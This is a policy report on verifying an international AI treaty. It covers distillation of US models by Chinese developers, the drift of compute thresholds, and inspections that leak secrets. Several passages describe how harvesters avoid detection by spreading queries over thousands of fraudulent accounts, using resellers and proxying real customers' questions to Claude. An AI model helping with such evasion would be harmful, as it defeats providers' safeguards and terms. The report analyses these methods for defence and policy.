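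*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, which itself distils from other models, argues that people exaggerate the effect of distillation. In this view, a teacher's answers mainly give the student a start, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to generate its own attempts at problems that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model without any examples of reasoning, which showed that the start is optional, although training was less efficient without it. If American companies cut off access, Chinese developers could also pay human experts to write examples, but this would cost much more.

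### What the developers have reported

Most public figures on harvesting come from Anthropic, which published its first account in February 2026. In June it wrote to two senators about Alibaba, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a third account, from September.

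| Anthropic's account | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three companies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | (included above) |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | (included above) |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 |
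| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million in one operation, which may overlap with June's | thousands across seven companies, according to the Free Press Journal |

Google has reported a smaller case, in which somebody sent Gemini 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model gains from them. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks that could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference. Researchers have also found that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

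Anthropic supports tighter export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, which are reasons to be cautious about its claims. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of their staff, and reports from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence.

### The September advisory

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory claims that the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since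 at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

The advisory names the teacher models in unusual detail. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That can explain only part of K3's ability, because the June shutdown left Moonshot with about a month of access at most before it published K3's weights. A month is long enough to influence the last stages of training but hardly all of it.

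The agencies also write that the campaigns proceeded "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns.

### The Chinese reply

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a November report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. An earlier Reuters review, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), found military researchers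 training defence systems on OpenAI and Anthropic outputs.

When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts replied that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In April the Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

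The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to the use of fake accounts and to breaches of terms of service. Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found that they contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

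The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement. In a White House memo in April, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios conceded that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full abilities, the Washington Examiner reports. The experiments fit the "one factor" account better, though none used a model as large as those in dispute.

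### Why harvesting looks like ordinary use

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any bank might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts together send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same skill.

Harvesters can make their activity harder to detect by spreading requests across many accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign in the spring averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, fewer than a busy programmer might make. Resellers of access make harvesting even harder to detect. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its harvesting with unrelated customers' requests.

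In September Anthropic described a method that almost removes the distinction. Some Chinese companies had passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The customers were real and wanted the answers, but the companies could keep copies for training. Other developers bought transcripts from resellers, so they could train on Claude's answers without querying it themselves.

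### What providers do about it

Anthropic bans commercial use of Claude in China and by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers can disguise where a customer is, so the ban mostly raises the cost of access, though it doesn't always do so. The September advisory describes a grey market that sells access for a fraction of the official price.

Providers also check identities more strictly. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types of account that harvesters had exploited most. The advisory recommends usage limits and closer attention to new accounts that reach those limits immediately. It also recommends that providers share warnings, because a network that spreads its queries over several companies may look harmless to each of them. No one has yet set up an organization to run such an exchange or said what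 legal protection its members would have.

Another defence makes the answers less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had a model write good reasoning and then rewrite it so that other models would learn less from it. Models trained on the rewritten version did worse. Asking the original model for unhelpful reasoning from the start had almost no effect. The advisory suggests lowering the quality of answers to suspected harvesters without telling them, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and not know why.

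A provider could also watermark its outputs and look for traces of the watermark in a rival's model. Those traces might help prove where a student model's skill came from, but translating or paraphrasing the answers before training would probably weaken the watermark. Anthropic did not list watermarking among its defences in February.

The record so far is not encouraging. Anthropic caught MiniMax in the middle of a campaign, but when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The larger counts in June and September came after Anthropic had tightened its checks, though better detection may explain some of the increase. No provider can count the campaigns it missed, so the share that providers catch is unknown.

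### Could a treaty ban it?

A ban on training with another model's answers would outlaw much normal work. Developers use models to clean data, translate text and write test questions, and Lambert calls such synthetic data perhaps the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. The web is also full of AI-written text, which a developer may collect unintentionally. A workable ban would have to be narrower, perhaps covering bulk collection of answers, without the provider's permission, to train a competing model. A breach would then depend on a private company's terms, which the company can change.

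Inspectors would then have to prove where the answers came from and what the developer did with them. The provider has the queries but cannot see the training. The developer has the training records, but even if it committed to them honestly, any answer it had translated would no longer match the provider's copy. When the teacher model only grades the student model's attempts, the student trains on its own text, which contains none of the teacher's words. Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation looks almost impossible, and that limiting chip sales would have far more effect.

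A treaty could more plausibly place duties on providers. Each government could require its companies to identify large customers, keep query logs for a set period and investigate complaints from the other side. Auditors could check whether a company did these things without determining what any particular student model had learned. But a duty that applied only above a set number of queries per account would miss queries spread across thousands of small accounts. Providers would also need to protect their customers' private conversations.

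How much effort this deserves depends on how much of the gap the answers close. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the same student with equal compute, only one of them on the teacher's answers, and test both on unseen tasks:

share of the gap closed = (score with answers − score without) ÷ (teacher's score − score without)

If the student trained on the teacher's answers scored 60, the student trained without them scored 50, and the teacher scored 70, the answers would have closed half the gap. The student without the answers should get the best substitute its developer could afford, such as work by human experts. Otherwise, the test would exaggerate what cutting off access could achieve. The experiment would be expensive because it would have to use models near the size of the leading ones, and the companies best placed to run it have a stake in the result.

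Withheld models provide some evidence in the meantime. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached hacking skills comparable to Mythos Preview's, which Anthropic had kept from general sale. The September advisory accuses Z.ai of harvesting from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, not from Mythos. Z.ai may still have benefited from the answers of weaker models or the filtered Fable 5, but it seems to have gained much of the remaining capability by other means.

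## Does computing power remain a usable measure of capability?

Distillation is one of several ways to reach a capability with less compute than its first developer needed. All of them threaten chip-based verification, which works only while dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute. If a few dozen chips were enough to train a leading model, inspectors would learn very little from a complete list of large clusters.

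### Why treaties would count compute

Ansari gives three reasons why governments settled on compute. They can detect it, because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a lot of power. They can deny it to others by controlling chip sales. They can also count it, which is much harder with algorithms or data. Daley adds that a training run produces evidence before the model is finished, while other governments still have time to respond.

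But compute is only a proxy for capability, and sometimes a poor one. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training a smaller model. A compute cap set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

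### How fast training gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls every year as developers improve their algorithms, training methods and data. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated the fall at a factor of about 2.8 a year, a figure that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes as its starting point. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates of 3 to 4 a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

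Some recent estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, says that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, "possibly even ten times or more". It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least training compute needed to reach each level of an Artificial Analysis index. The weighted average was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

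The estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI's includes everything that helps a latecomer catch up, such as distillation and better late-stage training, while some of the lower estimates cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage. A commenter on the MIRI post thought 60 was too high and 3 too low. The broader measure is more relevant to a treaty, since a government that cheats will use whatever works, but it would apply less well if there were no stronger models to learn from.

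The price of using AI is also falling, but this is a separate trend. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a graduate-level science test cost about 30 cents a question; less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first companies to reach it can briefly charge extra. The 13-fold figure should not be used to adjust a cap on training compute, because competition and cheaper chips can lower prices without changing the number of operations that training requires.

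Some evidence also suggests that small clusters benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10 per cent of compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the measured progress works this way, a cap on large runs would also slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. But the estimate for 2017 to 2023 relies on extrapolation and does not cover reasoning models, which appeared later.

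### How a threshold drifts

Suppose a capability takes T operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year.

operations needed after t years = T ÷ k^t

If k is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A treaty that still banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would then allow a developer to train nine such models, one after another, without exceeding the limit on any of them.

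The table converts this into chips, starting from the 32,000 H100s that would take 90 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | When one eight-chip server is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 7.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3,200 | 320 | 32 | 3.6 years |
| 20-fold | 1,600 | 80 | 4 | 2.8 years |

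The last column extrapolates a long way and ignores the possibility that small clusters gain less. Newer chips would have the opposite effect, since one Nvidia B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Still, the difference between the rows matters to negotiators. With a 3-fold gain each year, the run would fit on 750 chips, the threshold in America's new rule on rented computing, in about three and a half years. With a 10-fold gain, it would take about 20 months, less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

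### Computing longer when answering

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. The model can write out more reasoning, or it can try many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts raise the chance of success to

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99 per cent

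The attempts have to be independent, but they are rarely fully independent. They also use 100 times as much compute, none of which counts as training compute. Daley accepts that this can add new capabilities without a new training run.

Extra computing at answer time is less of a problem for inspectors if it takes many chips to make a model dangerous this way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that dangerous amounts of answer-time computing might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Inspectors would then have to monitor how owners use models as well as how they train them, which Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers much harder.

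Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw speed grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from memory and the connections between chips, so a register that recorded only rated speed would miss this extra growth.

### Training split across sites

Leading developers usually train a model on chips that sit close together and exchange data constantly. Newer methods let distant groups of chips work alone for longer before combining their results. Ansari reports that, as of 2025, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. A site sending a complete one-terabyte update at that interval would need about 3.5 gigabits a second, which an ordinary data-centre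 line can carry.

Spreading training across clusters weakens any rule based on cluster size. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Cloud companies that did not share customer records would each have seen only small jobs. Distributed training also weakens the proposal to divide data centres into groups of 128 chips with slow links between them, because research that Ansari cites has cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100.

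Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a register that tracked chips from the factory would still show them as missing. The largest run on scattered machines so far has been only about a thousandth the size of a leading one. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

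### Small models with large teachers

A compute threshold is easiest to evade when it applies to each model separately. A developer could train a large model under inspection, never release it, and use its answers to train a small one that falls below the limit. Ansari also describes developers enlarging a model after its first round of training, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of pretraining compute.

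A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. That would work if the same company trained both models and declared them honestly, but not if the student was trained on the answers of a foreign company's model, because the student's developer does not know how much compute the teacher took and has no reason to ask. Even with good accounting, an open-weight model gives everyone the results of a large amount of training for free.

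### Bigger runs, lower limits and a few years' delay

Supporters of compute limits reply that the leading models still take more compute every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about 5-fold a year for the largest runs. Building the best model will therefore still require a very large cluster, even though last year's best has become cheaper to reproduce. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing relative to current chips, so that inspectors track the leading developers rather than a fixed number of operations.

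This reply works well for an agreement to give warning of new models, but it is much weaker for a cap. If a treaty stops the largest training runs from growing, the leading developers stand still while everyone else catches up. The runs also cannot grow 5-fold a year forever. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the largest runs would take a growing share of it unless developers made them longer.

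Governments can instead lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. They would need a rule for doing so, because each party will want a value of k that suits its own industry. Two years after a treaty set a limit of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 10^25 if k were 3 and 2.5 × 10^23 if k were 20. Adjusting the limit could be awkward. The EU's AI Act lets regulators change its threshold of 10^25 operations but contains no formula for doing so, and one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10^26 because so much has changed since legislators chose it. A lower limit would also bring universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

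Barnett would try to slow the drift itself by restricting research that makes training more efficient. He thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. Fairly few people can advance the leading models, so inspectors might interview them regularly and notice if several disappeared into a secret project. But this plan would fail if AI systems did the research themselves. Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress comes from better data. If so, inspectors would also have to decide whether a company cleaning up its text collection was doing forbidden research.

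A limit that lasts three years could still be worth having, because governments could use the time to improve security and testing, or to find out whether their fears were justified. Daley defends training compute on roughly these terms, as useful to verify for now but not "a permanent proxy". Barnett adds that nobody may be able to tell when it is too late, and that efficiency gains are almost impossible to reverse, so governments should start tracking chips before deciding whether to limit anything.

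### What outsiders could see at Horinger

All this assumes that inspectors can tell roughly how much compute a country has. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, shows how much they might learn without entering a site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began by counting the cooling units in satellite pictures. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that it probably houses no powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the site have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and coloured ghosting around the fans suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

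Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a data centre. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, since only about 76 per cent of racks in the area are reportedly occupied, and puts the power in use at 170 megawatts. The resulting estimate of computing power is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

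The ranking is fairly secure, because even the top of the interval is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. But the interval extends from just enough for one 90-day run of 10^26 operations to enough for four at once, so an outside estimate could not show how many forbidden runs Horinger had room for. The estimate also depends heavily on the chips being Huawei's. If they were H100s instead, 170 megawatts would power about 120,000 of them at the power use assumed earlier.

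Ownership can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, part of a VNET project. It holds AI chips equivalent to 123,000 H100s, which ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. Researchers find such sites partly through company announcements, news reports and social media, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and a government hiding a data centre would suppress all three. If efficiency gains cut the compute needed to a third each year, the run that draws 45 megawatts today will draw 5 in two years, and the cooling for 5 megawatts is much easier to overlook.

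### The trend that would show failure

The number to watch is the minimum compute needed to train a model with a particular dangerous capability. Baker and colleagues designed their checks to detect training runs that use thousands of chips for months. A thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, so once a smaller run is enough, a cheat could stay below the scale the checks are designed for. A state with a hidden stock of chips would be able to evade the checks sooner. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in two years the 30,000 chips that a search of China might miss could match the result of today's 10^26-operation run in 11 days.

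Existing figures track this only indirectly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. That lag measures how soon people can run a capability at home, but the developers of those small models may have used a great deal of compute to train them. It would be better if independent teams trained models of several sizes every year, using the best public methods, and tested them on unseen tasks. They would need to train models both from scratch and from the best open-weight model, because the second route could make a treaty fail years before the first did.

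## Can monitoring show compliance without exposing secrets?

Epoch AI's high estimate of the computing power at Horinger is about four times its low one. Inspectors inside the buildings could count the chips, but they would also learn things China has reason to hide from the United States even if it is not cheating. American companies and agencies would worry just as much about Chinese inspectors. Governments might therefore refuse inspections that engineers could easily carry out.

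### Why arms control is rare

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't save some of that money by agreeing to arm less. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that states also avoid agreements because those inspections may reveal too much.

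In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheater loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. To deter cheating, monitors need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting the effort if λ is 10 per cent, and 59 per cent if λ is 15 per cent. AI is a hard case because a state that has stolen a model or found a cheaper way to train one could succeed quickly.

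The model also sets an upper limit on monitoring. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds that limit, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

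The secret a state wants to protect is sometimes a weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would see how little ammunition and equipment it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

### What a data centre would give away

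Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worst where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the weapon. A large data centre may run a bank's software, train a commercial chatbot, sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency and plan supplies for an army. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would have to examine machines that all these customers share.

| Evidence | What it would tell inspectors | What else a rival could learn |
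|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether the site could carry out a forbidden run | How much computing the state could switch to military work in a crisis, and where it is short of equipment |
| Power use over time | Whether a large job is running | When experiments start and stop, and how often the machines fail |
| Network records | Whether many chips are training one model together | How the developer organises its training, and when a secret customer is busy |
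| Signed records of jobs | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | How fast a laboratory is working and when its next model may be ready |

Daley gives most of the examples in the right-hand column. Encrypting the data would not remove them all. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the timing of jobs can reveal a research strategy even when nobody can read the data or the model. It also cites demonstrations that users of the same multi-chip machine can pick up signals from one another's work. A program that inspectors ran beside a secret job might pick up signals from that job too.

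A government could move its secret work to separate buildings and keep inspectors out of them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise, according to Coe and Vaynman. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. The exempt buildings would be the obvious place to hide a training run that an AI treaty forbids, so the treaty would have to limit the number of chips inside them. A limit of a thousand H100s would make a run of 10^26 operations impractically slow, but an intelligence agency may want many more than that.

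### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that attempts to solve the secrecy problem can make it worse. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The treaty would only give warning, without capping anything. He thinks both sides might want such a treaty if neither expected a small lead in AI to last.

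Even under this modest treaty, fear of spying could lead a government to limit the data it hands over, leaving the other country unsure whether it is complying. The treaty's opponents in the other country could then use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which would require more access and increase the fear of spying.

Suppose China gives inspectors hourly power readings instead of per-second ones, because per-second readings would show how a laboratory organises its training. Inspectors cannot use the hourly readings to rule out a small hidden job running alongside a declared one. American senators then call the treaty unverifiable unless inspectors can also tap the network cables. The cables carry far more sensitive information than the power meter, so China becomes less willing to cooperate.

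Better software for analysing the data would not necessarily help, because a system that can find a hidden run in rough data may also be able to work out a rival's development schedule by combining that data with satellite images, hiring and publications. Inspectors may keep their records for years, so a government has to consider what future AI systems could extract from them.

The loop is plausible, but the INF Treaty negotiations show that governments can reverse it. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, and in the second round they asked for access to only one missile factory. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. Reciprocity could moderate demands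 in an AI treaty too, because if the United States demanded taps on cables in Inner Mongolia, it would have to accept Chinese taps in Texas.

### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system would have to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they were not supposed to see. The inspected state would have to be able to check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. The treaty's technical body would say which attackers the system was meant to withstand, then test how much information leaked when somebody asked many questions or combined the answers with other data.

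For the INF Treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that showed inspectors whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another INF device, which distinguished the banned type from the permitted one by measuring neutrons. The paper argues that AI has no comparable measurement that trained experts can check against an objective standard.

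Even nuclear scientists are still working out how to verify compliance without exposing secrets. American and Russian treaties have focused on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads, whose designs are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports that a partnership of more than 25 states is still developing tools for verifying disarmament.

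Optimists think cryptography and special hardware can provide the filter that AI verification lacks. A zero-knowledge proof or a chip's signed record could show that a developer had followed a rule without revealing the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes rechecking a developer's work on computers that are cut off from outside networks and have their memory wiped. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, although much of the hardware does not exist yet. An article in Lawfare, which builds on the report by Harack and colleagues, says verification is "possible, but it is not trivial".

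Little evidence exists so far on how much such systems leak. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He does not think this work shows that a whole treaty system could protect secrets from a hostile state.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) calculates how much information a different design could leak. An AI auditor inside a secure processor reads confidential files and answers only true-or-false questions about them. The system limits the number of questions, so a hostile questioner can extract at most about 80 bits a session. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 100 billion sessions. But a single bit can reveal whether a site works for the air force, and 1,000 sessions could yield 10 kilobytes, or several pages of notes. One version also requires users to entrust some of the confidential information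 to the AI company that supplies the auditor.

A published requirement can itself reveal a secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if the requirement is so specific that only one system could meet it, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. According to *Privacy Foundations*, signed hardware records show that a particular program ran, but not that it enforced the right rules about what to disclose.

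Monitoring also has to reveal some secrets. Under Daley's treaty, each side would learn when the other was starting a large training run, and so roughly when to expect its next model. Filtering out that information would defeat the purpose of the treaty. The optimists have a better case that monitoring can protect weights, code and customers' data, which inspectors don't need to see for themselves.

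Coe and Vaynman suggest giving a third party full access on condition that it reports only whether each state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why a government might not. Filterability would reduce the need for that trust by limiting what the third party could learn.

### How much doubt is acceptable

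A filtered system would still leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much they could accept. The Soviet Union and the United States failed to agree on this in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the number of inspections, while Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

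Suppose seismographs recorded 50 tremors a year that might have been nuclear tests, and one of them was a test. Inspecting three at random would give a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 14 per cent chance. Good intelligence would raise both figures. But a seismologist could not calculate how high the chance had to be, because that depended on how much a secret test would matter and how much a Soviet leader would fear being caught.

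Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. One long argument was about muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The effect was real, but a cheating state would have needed suitable geology and had to build the cavity and contain the explosion without other signs revealing the test. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all this would go well and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

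Similar arguments would arise over an AI treaty. A spot check of a chip register, for example, would almost certainly expose a large diversion of chips but would probably miss a small one. Supporters would emphasize the large diversions it could catch, and opponents the small ones it could miss. Daley expects some opponents to propose "killer amendments", demands that look like engineering requirements but are meant to block the agreement.

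One proposal would have a panel of experts test both sides' claims, using threat models agreed in advance. The experts would disclose their funding, have others repeat their tests and report the uncertainty in their results. Sensitive methods could stay secret as long as both sides trusted the panel. Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to raise suspicions early and in private, warning that positions tend to harden when disputes are public. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after its commission failed to resolve accusations from both sides.

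Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics is a problem only because inspections usually do expose secrets. If inspections didn't, governments could accept enough of them to satisfy their rivals' hawks. But politics can also defeat a treaty that requires no inspectors. SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range missiles and bombers, relied entirely on national technical means. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept the United States from ratifying it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says both sides must be open to a deal before the espionage problem matters, and finds little sign of such openness now.

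### A joint test

Scientists can begin testing verification methods before governments agree on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, with specialists from both sides of the Cold War, began meeting in Geneva in 1976 and spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force. According to Uppsala University (2026), the treaty's monitoring system has 337 facilities and is a model for monitoring computing continuously, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

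Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for another 20-year project. He wants short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Some work has begun on a small scale. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes of whether AI agents leak sensitive data during 12 realistic tasks. But those two countries are on good terms, and they were testing AI agents rather than monitoring equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other.

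A test could settle the matter by measuring detection and leakage on the same equipment. Each country would set aside a data centre with a few thousand chips and run a mix of commercial jobs and invented secret ones. In some trials, the host would also hide a forbidden training run. Visiting inspectors would see only the filtered output and judge whether the host was cheating.

A second visiting team would act as spies, using the same output and any public information it could find to look for secrets the host had planted, such as the size of a model or the days when a fictional intelligence agency used the site. A third team would look for the same secrets using only public information.

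leakage = share of secrets found with the monitoring data − share found without it

If the inspectors caught all of 29 hidden runs, the governments could be 95 per cent confident that the system would detect more than 90 per cent of runs hidden in the same ways. Trials with no hidden run would show how often the inspectors raised a false alarm. The teams would then repeat the test with more and less detailed data. Both governments would have to set the minimum detection rate and the maximum acceptable leakage beforehand. If no level of detail met both limits, Daley's doubts about filterability would be justified, at least for that equipment.

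It would be harder to prove that monitoring doesn't leak secrets than to prove that it detects violations. *Privacy Foundations* explains that an audit can disprove a privacy claim by finding an attack that works, but cannot prove the claim, because a stronger attack may exist. The governments could partly address this by keeping the trial records and having the newest AI models search them for the planted secrets every year. If a later model found something the original team had missed, the governments would know to delete real monitoring records sooner.

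## Can inspectors check the software in a weapon?

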